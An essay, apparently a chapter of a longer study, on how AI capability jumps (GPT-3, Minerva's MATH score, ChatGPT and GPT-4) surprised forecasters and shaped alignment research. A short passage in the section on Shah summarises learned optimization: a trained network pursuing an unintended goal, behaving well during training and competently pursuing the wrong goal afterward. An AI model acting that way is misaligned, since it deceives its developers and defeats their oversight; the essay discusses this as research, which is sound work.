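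On March 21, 2019, an online forum user wrote down guesses about GPT-3, then scored them after its release. The user correctly predicted that it would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. The guess of 400 gigabytes of text was fairly close to the actual 570. But the user expected the model to handle pictures as well, and did not mention learning from examples, the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

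The writer Gwern Branwen is often credited with foreseeing GPT-3 because of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay arguing that simple neural networks become more intelligent, without new algorithms, as they grow and train on more varied data. According to the essay, a model can predict much of a text from spelling and common phrases, but to predict the rest it has to track who is alive in a story, or account for the fact that ice cream in a freezer will not melt. These cases are rare and barely affect the average loss, so a model learns to handle them only after it has exhausted the easier gains. Memorizing individual sums is likewise simpler than learning addition until the data contains so many sums that the general method takes less space.

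Gwern wrote this after seeing the result, in an essay that first appeared as a commentary on the GPT-3 paper in the newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020). Gwern admitted there to having expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters and to having thought that the gains from size were starting to shrink. In the essay's question-and-answer section, Gwern answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern called the decade's progress easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. But Moravec's 1998 forecast was about when computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become affordable, not whether a text predictor would learn new tasks from its prompt.

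GPT-3 does not meet the one-in-ten rule for a capability surprise, because nobody seems to have recorded a low probability for it. The evidence of surprise is testimony, but it is fairly consistent. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the few-shot behavior surprising and noted that it was mostly absent in GPT-2. Participants in a meeting on GPT-3, described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), found it remarkable that such abilities had come from scale alone.

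GPT-3 arrived about eight months ahead of the trend in model size. The largest models of its type grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion, in Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a year later. At that rate, another tenfold increase would have taken nearly a year, but it took just over three months. The lead reflects OpenAI's willingness to spend money more than the difficulty of the task, since any company with the budget could have trained a model as large.

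### "A disappointing paper"

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), a heavy user of GPT-2, reacted within days in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had shown that making this kind of model bigger produces striking results, and GPT-3 had shown the same thing at a larger scale. The few-shot scores were usually worse than those of smaller fine-tuned models, and a practitioner could beat them with a few days' work on a dataset.

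The more interesting criticism was about the word "learners". If GPT-3 already knew how to add, it should need at most one or two examples to recognize that the user wanted addition, and a fiftieth would add nothing. If it was instead working out the rules from the examples, that would be a remarkable general reasoning ability, but ordinary arithmetic was a poor test of it. nostalgebraist suggested testing for it with invented rules of arithmetic, which the model could not have seen in training.

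The paper's results give some support to both sides. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with fifty, and the largest model gained almost nothing after the first, as one would expect from nostalgebraist's account. But on removing random punctuation from the middle of a word, GPT-3's score rose from 8 percent with no examples to 45 percent with one and 67 percent with a hundred. That puzzle is unlikely to be common on the internet, so the model was probably learning something from the examples.

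A commenter replied that performance on eight of the tasks had barely changed across several model sizes and then risen sharply, and that other tasks might do the same in a still larger model. nostalgebraist saw mostly noise in those graphs. This is plausible for some of the eight. CB, for example, has only 56 test questions, so the rise from 66 to 82 percent between the two largest models amounts to nine more correct answers. Noise can't explain the arithmetic results, because each task had 2,000 problems. It is also unlikely to explain the result on the hardest round of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Smaller models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, while GPT-3 scored 40 percent, and Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of a score at 1.2 points.

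In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, including the criticism of "learning", but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting one imaginable on such models, since it was valuable to know what happened at that scale even if the answer was nothing new. OpenAI intended people to use the model through few-shot prompting, which nostalgebraist had assumed was only a demonstration, and nostalgebraist was "blindsided" when the company began selling access to the model soon afterward.

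The benchmark scores turned out to be unreliable, too high in some cases and too low in others. A year later, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah covered *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in the Alignment Newsletter. The paper showed that researchers had often chosen their prompts using many more labeled examples than the prompts contained, which made few-shot learning look better than it was. But a reader of nostalgebraist's post reported that someone had closed half the gap on the word-meaning task, where GPT-3 had scored no better than guessing, by rewording the prompt. Gwern later wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failed test may only mean that nobody found the right prompt, which matters a great deal when the test is for a dangerous capability.

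Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper met with "much scoffing" in May, but that within half a year it had won a best-paper award and researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. OpenAI itself was cautious, writing in a press statement about the paper that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling" and that GPT-3 would need to be combined with new ideas.

### Shah and learned optimization

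Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in the newsletter in 2020 of having long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on enough different tasks could produce a general ability to adapt to new ones. Shah called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of this, but was puzzled that the model needed 50 examples of addition.

Shah connected the result to "learned optimization", a danger that Hubinger and colleagues had described in 2019. Training is a search in which the developer adjusts a network until it scores well. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting network might run its own search, pursuing a goal that happened to give good scores during training but was not what the developer wanted. The network could then behave well in training and competently pursue the wrong goal afterward.

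GPT-3 made one part of this story more believable, because a simple training objective had produced a procedure that adapts to new tasks while the model is running. Shah saw the result as evidence that networks learn to reason generally, but not that they learn to search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. That distinction seems right, because continuing a pattern in a prompt shows flexibility, and the GPT-3 experiments did not test whether the model had goals.

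### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many results like GPT-3's arithmetic. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

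success = *p*²⁰

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

On a task with many steps, a tenth more accuracy per step can raise success on the whole task almost sevenfold. Counting only completed tasks can therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic to give credit for nearly correct answers, the performance curves became much smoother. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

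The compounding of errors across digits explains only part of the improvement in two-digit addition. If every answer had three digits and the model's errors in each were independent, the scores of 11.9, 55.5 and 100 percent would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 49, 82 and 100 percent. This rise is more gradual, but accuracy still increases by 33 points between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller. Most of the real answers have only two digits, or three starting with a 1, so compounding would explain even less.

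Other work suggests how smooth loss and sudden abilities can coexist. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that networks learn many separate skills, each more or less all at once, starting with those that help most often. Thousands of these small steps add up to a smooth curve. Judging by its title, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim about tokens, the words and word fragments that models predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

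Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump inside the model. For safety, though, the score for the whole task is often the one that matters. A cyberattack that needs 20 correct steps does no harm at 12 percent reliability per target if defenders notice the failures, but it does a great deal of harm at 82 percent. Their argument implies that developers can get some warning of such a rise by measuring the individual steps. Developers need to have thought of the task first, however, and nobody had been tracking few-shot learning in this way before GPT-3.

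### Alignment research moves to language models

Work on aligning language models began before GPT-3. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2. Five members of that team also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI described the job of one of them, Jeffrey Wu, as fine-tuning language models "to learn from humans". GPT-3 therefore gave researchers a better model for work they had already begun on learning from human feedback. OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to build ChatGPT.

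In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a proposal that drew more directly on GPT-3. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra pointed out that GPT-3 might already contain more knowledge of some subjects than many of its users had. Its training data included a great deal about medicine, for example, but because it was trained to continue text, it may answer a question about symptoms as an anonymous forum user would. Cotra suggested that researchers try to get the best medical advice the model could produce, using feedback only from people with less medical knowledge than the model. Doctors could then check how well the method had worked.

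This was a small version of the problem that alignment researchers expected to face with more advanced AI, when no doctor would be available to check the answers, and they could already measure it. Christiano's iterated amplification had addressed the same problem in 2017, but by analogy to a Go program, when no model could usefully discuss a contract or an illness. Cotra's agenda appeared after GPT-3 and used it as a central example, so it counts as a shift that the jump helped cause.

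Other researchers began to use the models to study how AI goes wrong. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked GPT-3 and other models 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs. The best model answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person. Larger models were better at imitating human text, including its mistakes, and were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The experiment was useful only because the models were strong enough to answer the questions.

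Funding for alignment research also followed GPT-3, although the link is looser. In *Four technical topics for which Open Phil is soliciting grant proposals*, Shah described Open Philanthropy's call for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, with grants of up to $1 million over two years. The topics fit the new interest in large models, but Shah does not give GPT-3 as the reason for the call, and some of this funding might have come anyway.

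Some people who discussed the result online also changed their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post went from 60 to 90 percent confidence that language models could be scaled up further. This sixfold increase in the odds implies that the commenter considered the result six times as likely if scaling worked as if it did not. The same person's estimate that the world was within five years of "some sort of transformative AI" rose only from about 20 to 30 percent. Another commenter's confidence that current techniques would lead to superintelligence rose from under 30 percent to over 60. Neither had published their earlier estimates beforehand, so hindsight bias may have distorted the size of the change.

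Forecasters also started using the GPT-3 paper as data. *Predictions for GPT-N* compared scores on 63 benchmarks across the eight model sizes, judging most of the trends by eye. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* extended the curves to ask when such models might transform the economy, but warned that the extrapolations were shaky because many benchmarks would probably remain unsolved after another hundredfold increase in computing power. This use of the data had a more lasting effect than any single estimate because it gave later arguments about timelines a set of numbers to start from.

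The founding of Anthropic in 2021 is the hardest effect to judge. At least six of its founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Sam McCandlish. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI came to believe especially strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not make them safe. He thus linked the founding to GPT-3, but he was speaking in hindsight as a leader of the company, and he gave GPT-2 equal credit. He had also been working on safety before either model. GPT-3 probably strengthened the founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI, but there is no good evidence that they would have stayed without it.

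### Was the response proportionate?

GPT-3 posed little immediate danger. Brown and colleagues had followed online forums where people discussed fraud and disinformation, and found people talking about using language models but no cases where anyone had succeeded. But GPT-3 showed that a company could give a model broad new abilities by spending more money, with very few new ideas. Gwern estimated that training cost about $5 million, which is trivial for a large technology company.

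Alignment researchers were right to turn to language models, which became the most important kind of AI system. Those who did so early had a few years of practice before the public took notice. They could also test their proposals on real models and see whether they failed, which they could not do when reasoning by analogy with Go.

The alignment field's response was slower and smaller than the result warranted. Cotra's proposal came ten months after the GPT-3 paper, and Open Philanthropy's grant limit was a fifth of what GPT-3 had cost to train. Researchers had time to prepare because other companies also hesitated. Gwern noted in late October 2020 that no one else had yet released a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG. But OpenAI itself had said that scaling was probably near its limits, so a cautious commitment was a reasonable bet in 2020.

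The biggest omission was a systematic search for dangerous abilities before each release. GPT-3 had shown that a model's abilities depend on the prompt and that its developers could not list them in advance. A search would have addressed this risk, the only one GPT-3 had plainly demonstrated, at a modest expense compared with training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* describes a meeting whose participants discussed "red-teaming", in which people deliberately probe a model for problems such as bias and misuse.

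## Exam and competition mathematics scores, 2021 to 2023

The evidence that Go and GPT-3 surprised people is mostly what they said afterward. The evidence is better for the 2022 exam and mathematics scores, because forecasters had written down probabilities the year before, with money at stake. Both the forecasters and the researcher who had commissioned the forecasts badly underestimated the scores.

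### The tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. When it came out in September 2020, most models did little better than guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44 percent. Cotra and Piper, on Planned Obsolescence, put expert performance in every subject at 89.8 percent.

The MATH benchmark tests problem solving more than knowledge. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented its 12,500 problems, collected from American high-school contests. In one, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose (the answer is 7). Only the final answer counts. The team gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator.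 A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The best language model, a version of GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, solved 6.9 percent of the test problems.

Larger models scored only slightly higher. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger had raised its score from 5.4 to 6.9 percent, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a score of 40 percent would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives the 10³⁵ parameters that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They therefore warned that progress would also need better algorithms.

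Two of their other experiments turned out to matter more than the extrapolation. Extra training on mathematics exercises let a small GPT-2 match a GPT-3 model 130 times its size without that training. Having GPT-2 write out a full solution before answering lowered its score from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, probably because early mistakes led to errors in the rest of the solution. The team thought this approach might help once models made fewer mistakes.

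### The contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped create the MATH and MMLU tests. In 2021 his research group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision tests by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On one of the vision tests, which measured robustness, the best score later came in below the forecast. Forecasters gave full probability distributions, and Hypermind's scoring rule paid the most, on average, to those who reported their real beliefs. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years.

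For MATH, the crowd predicted scores of 12.7 percent in 2022, 21 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Steinhardt published these numbers in August 2021 and wrote that the 2025 figure surprised him. His own estimate for that year would have been very uncertain, but he was not sure that his range would have reached 50 percent. He assumed that the forecasters were right and raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years.

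| Test | Best score when forecast (%) | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9 | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 44 | 57.1 | 67.5 |

Both results were above the crowd's 90 percent intervals. If those intervals left equal probability on each side, the forecasters had given each result at most a 5 percent chance, a surprisal of at least 4.3 bits. Both therefore count as capability surprises. The MATH score came about three years earlier than the crowd's median forecast implied. Steinhardt gave no number, but he had doubted that such a score was within his range even for 2025, so it probably meets the one-in-ten rule for him as well.

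The forecast error on MMLU was smaller and became visible sooner. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60 percent in December 2021, already above the forecast for the following June. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but trained on much more text, set the 67.5 percent record in March 2022.

Other skilled forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, so Hypermind's crowd was not unusually poor. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The score of 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be higher even four years later. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster who entered the Hypermind contest, missed by even more than the crowd. But Lifland competed in other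 tournaments as part of Samotsvety, so the two forecasts may not be independent.

### How Minerva solved the problems

The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started with PaLM, a general language model Google had already trained, and made three additions but kept the same kind of neural network.

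The Minerva team began by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Programs that collect web text often strip out formulas, so an equation may be missing from the middle of an explanation. The team kept the notation intact, which gave the model examples of how people move between words and symbols.

They then used chain-of-thought prompting, giving the model four problems with worked solutions so that it would write out its own steps before answering. Writing out the steps lets a model build on its earlier results instead of doing the whole calculation while producing a few symbols. The technique had worked well on easier problems. Steinhardt estimated in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) that it had added about 40 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

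Finally, they had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 15 percent of the time. In 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 26 times and that wrong answer about 10 times, so the vote will almost certainly be correct. On a harder problem, the right answer might appear in 10 percent of attempts and one tempting mistake in 30 percent, so the vote will almost always be wrong. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of problem, single attempts will score 25 percent on average, and voting will score about 50 percent.

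The largest Minerva used 64 attempts per problem and the smaller versions used 256. These are the percentages of MATH problems that each version solved:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough. The largest PaLM had about 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 they had tested, and scored only 2 points higher. But they had expected progress to require conceptual breakthroughs, and Google got most of Minerva's gain by training on suitable text and choosing the most common answer from many attempts. The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM with only one attempt per problem.

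Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorized the answers. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved with high confidence, searched its web training data for close matches, and found none. When they changed the wording or numbers in 20 other problems, its accuracy did not clearly drop. However, about 8 percent of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30 percent among the hardest problems.

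### Possible excuses

Steinhardt considered whether the contest had produced careless forecasts. An average participant could expect to win only about $20 for each test and year, and some may not have tried very hard. Hypermind's cap on the spread of a forecast may have made the MMLU miss look worse, but even Lifland, the participant who complained about the cap, did not think it explained the MATH result. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, which Steinhardt paid well and which used software without the cap.

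The forecasters were also unlucky that Google published Minerva on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted toward that year's result. If it had come out a day later, the official result would have been the old record of 6.9 percent, and their prediction of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic. But Minerva would then have counted toward 2023, for which they had predicted 21 percent, so they would have underestimated that year's result instead.

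A better explanation is that the forecasters relied too much on how slowly MATH scores had risen with model size. Researchers had tried few models and methods on the test, so forecasters had little reason to be confident about how the next ones would do. Owain Evans, a co-author of *TruthfulQA*, noted that LAMBADA scores had risen from 7 to 49 percent within a year of the test's release. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80 percent on MATH more than a 5 percent chance, though he acknowledged that this was hindsight. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland similarly attributed both misses to giving too little weight to how fast models had mastered other new language tests, and to underestimating how many easy improvements people would find after GPT-3 made language models popular.

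### Forecasts for 2023 and 2024

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the scores for June 2023. They listed improvements that nobody had yet made to Minerva. For example, a better way of choosing among its answers might add 8 points, and more training on mathematics might add about 5. Steinhardt expected a total gain of about 21 points, to 71 percent, if a large company made a serious effort. He also extrapolated the average gain since MATH came out, which he put at 2.9 points a month. Assuming progress would slow to 60 percent of that rate, he got 71 again. He allowed for a 12 percent chance of no significant progress, adjusted toward the somewhat higher forecast on Metaculus, and settled on a median of 73, with an 80 percent interval from 55 to 90.

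The result on MATH was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. His median forecast for MMLU was 82 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, at his 66th percentile. The Hypermind crowd's MMLU forecast was much less accurate, with a median of only 72.5 percent in July. Steinhardt had calculated that a model combining Chinchilla's general knowledge with Minerva's skill in science and mathematics would score about 74 percent, so existing methods could probably already beat the crowd's median.

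Later accounts have obscured this improvement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites Steinhardt's percentiles as evidence that forecasters underestimated progress again, but the MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he slightly overestimated it.

Forecasts for 2024 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions in 2022 and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters' first predictions for MATH, from around July, had a 95th percentile of 55 percent. Most of them evidently had not accounted for Minerva, which had already reached 50 percent. They raised their forecasts by the final stage in the fall, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

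The final forecasts were still too low. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the first outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the probabilities that each group had given to the results:

| Group | MATH (%) | Surprisal (bits) | MMLU (%) | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 21.4 | 2.2 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters | 9.3 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

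By the one-in-ten rule, both results surprised the superforecasters but not the experts. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped, although the experts may also have had an advantage in the first stage because they heard about Minerva sooner. The best MATH score had reached 94.8 percent by January 1, 2025, according to the outcome of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* By then, the test was too easy to show much further progress.

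### Changes in timelines

Lifland gave the clearest account of changing his mind. Before the results, he gave transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) about an even chance of arriving by 2060. In July 2022 he moved that date to about 2050, and raised his estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from a little over 10 percent to about 20 percent. He also moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He attributed the new date for transformative AI partly to MATH, and partly to rethinking his skepticism and to the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster.

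Lifland admitted that his method was fragile because he was adjusting his forecasts according to how surprised he felt, without a clear idea of which abilities AI still lacked. When a reader suggested that everyone should expect human-level AI sooner because progress kept beating forecasts, Lifland replied that two tests were not enough to show this. An earlier review of Metaculus questions had found weak evidence that forecasters expected *more* AI progress than occurred. His caution was reasonable given what he knew, but AI systems reached the olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025, eight years earlier than he had forecast.

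In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by 2026. One was a score above 90 percent on MATH without a calculator. In November 2022 Barnett said he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded that December. Minerva had brought the MATH milestone closer, but the timing of Barnett's concession suggests that GPT-4 also influenced him.

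### Changes in research

Steinhardt's contest influenced forecasting more than any line of safety research. In response to the contest's inaccurate forecasts, he published his own predictions and urged other machine-learning researchers to do the same. In 2023, Cotra and Piper cited the MATH and MMLU results when they asked experts to record forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

The forecasting habit lasted, though it is hard to say how much of it began with MATH. AI Digest released the survey of forecasts for 2025, and a second round followed for 2026. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a group that studies possible paths to advanced AI, invited people to enter the second round and reported how some of its staff had ranked among the 413 entrants in the first, with Kokotajlo 41st. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects regular predictions about AI from a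 standing panel, as it explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra scored her own predictions from that January. By early March, AI agents' progress on long software tasks had already made one look too conservative.

Researchers also tried to predict test scores from computing power. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI compared 36 model sizes across 11 designs and found that overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench rose fairly smoothly along an S-shaped curve. Such a curve could give safety researchers some warning of what larger models will do. It would have helped less with Minerva, because most of that jump came from extra mathematical training and voting, which a curve based on model size and general training would not capture.

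There is no good evidence that the MATH result started or enlarged a program of alignment research. *What if we don't need a hard left turn to reach AGI* (2022) called Minerva probably the most important AI advance of the year, but criticized people who had shortened their timelines because of language models for not changing their ideas about how advanced AI would behave. That criticism applies to Lifland's account, which gives new dates and a higher risk of catastrophe but no new view of what the danger would look like.

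A model that solved half of a set of contest problems posed no danger, so the result did not call for emergency measures. The response was a quick, well-targeted correction to forecasting that took little effort, and Steinhardt's next predictions were much better. But it was too small for safety planning. Better forecasts only help if someone uses them to decide when safeguards must be ready. Anyone designing a safeguard in 2021 who expected AI to reach 50 percent on MATH in 2025 would have had three years less than planned.

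The result was also a reason to test existing models more thoroughly. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, a model OpenAI was already selling, on MATH, and it scored 19.1 percent, nearly three times the published record. A safety researcher relying on that record in June 2022 would have badly underestimated the model. Running the test with a good prompt would have corrected the error with little effort.

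## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

Few people outside AI noticed Minerva's mathematics score in June 2022. On November 30 of that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, and on March 14, 2023, it released GPT-4, a stronger model that paying ChatGPT users could try. The two releases surprised people for different reasons, though news coverage often treated them as one event. ChatGPT's abilities were mostly old, and the surprise was how many people wanted to talk to a language model. GPT-4 surprised people with large, measurable gains in reasoning and programming.

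### The popularity of ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. To turn it into a chatbot, OpenAI used the method of learning from human feedback that it had applied to GPT-2 in 2019. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. People then ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly.

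This kind of training can make a model much more useful without teaching it many new facts or skills. OpenAI reported in early 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on sale for almost a year. He could not explain why ChatGPT had become so popular.

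ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, as Mannie (2023) reported for Global News. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet. This growth does not count as a capability surprise because it reflects popularity rather than ability, but it mattered for safety because it drew money and competitors into the field and left less time to prepare.

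OpenAI had worried that releasing GPT-4 could speed up competition. According to the safety document it published with the model, it asked forecasters how to reduce this risk, and they suggested waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly. OpenAI had already held GPT-4 back for about seven months after it finished training in August 2022.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT popular, came partly from alignment research, and some people in the field blamed that research for speeding up AI. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method, argued in January 2023 that its benefits outweighed its effect on the pace of development.

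### GPT-4's test scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the new model with GPT-3.5 on a wide range of exams and benchmarks:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy programming problems | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
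| LeetCode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| GRE writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |

The gains were largest on problems that need several steps of reasoning, but GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing exam. Training on human feedback raised GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exam questions only from 73.7 percent to 74.0 percent.

Some of the scores overstate the gains. OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's practice set in GPT-4's training data. It also reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of bar exam takers, but Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) found that this comparison group included many people who had already failed once. The paper placed GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a more typical group and at about the 48th percentile of people who had passed. The engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy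 programming contest problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had seen the older problems in training.

OpenAI had predicted part of GPT-4's performance in advance. It trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted their losses to a curve,

loss = *a* · *C*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is computing power, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI predicted its final loss accurately shortly after the main training run began.

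The prediction for programming was more ambitious because it concerned a skill. For each problem in HumanEval, OpenAI measured the share of a model's attempts that worked. It then took the average of the negative logarithms of these shares, which falls as a model improves, and assumed that

average of −log(pass rate) = *α* · *C*^(−*k*)

If a small model solves a typical problem in 10 percent of its attempts, the negative logarithm of its pass rate is 2.30. With a *k* of 0.1, a thousand times the computing power would halve that to about 1.15, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 32 percent. OpenAI made its prediction before GPT-4's training was complete, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and GPT-4's actual result was close to the prediction.

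That success covered only some of the problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and grouped the rest by difficulty, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also described a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. OpenAI published no advance predictions for the bar exam or for most other tests in the table.

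Outside forecasters' numerical predictions were not far off for GPT-4. Its MMLU score of 86.4 percent had a surprisal of only 1.6 bits under Steinhardt's forecast from the previous July, and it was close to the trend. The best MMLU score had risen from 44 percent in September 2020 to 67.5 percent in March 2022, or 1.3 points a month. At that rate, it would have reached 86.4 percent about two and a half months later than it did.

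### What AI researchers had expected

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers when AI will reach certain milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers that 352 researchers gave in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 738 responses between June 12 and August 3, 2022. ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed.

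The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the forecasts with events, using judges to decide which milestones AI had reached. They ruled that ChatGPT met five new ones. The table gives the years by which each survey put the chance of success at 50 percent:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2022 | 2027 |
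| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 |

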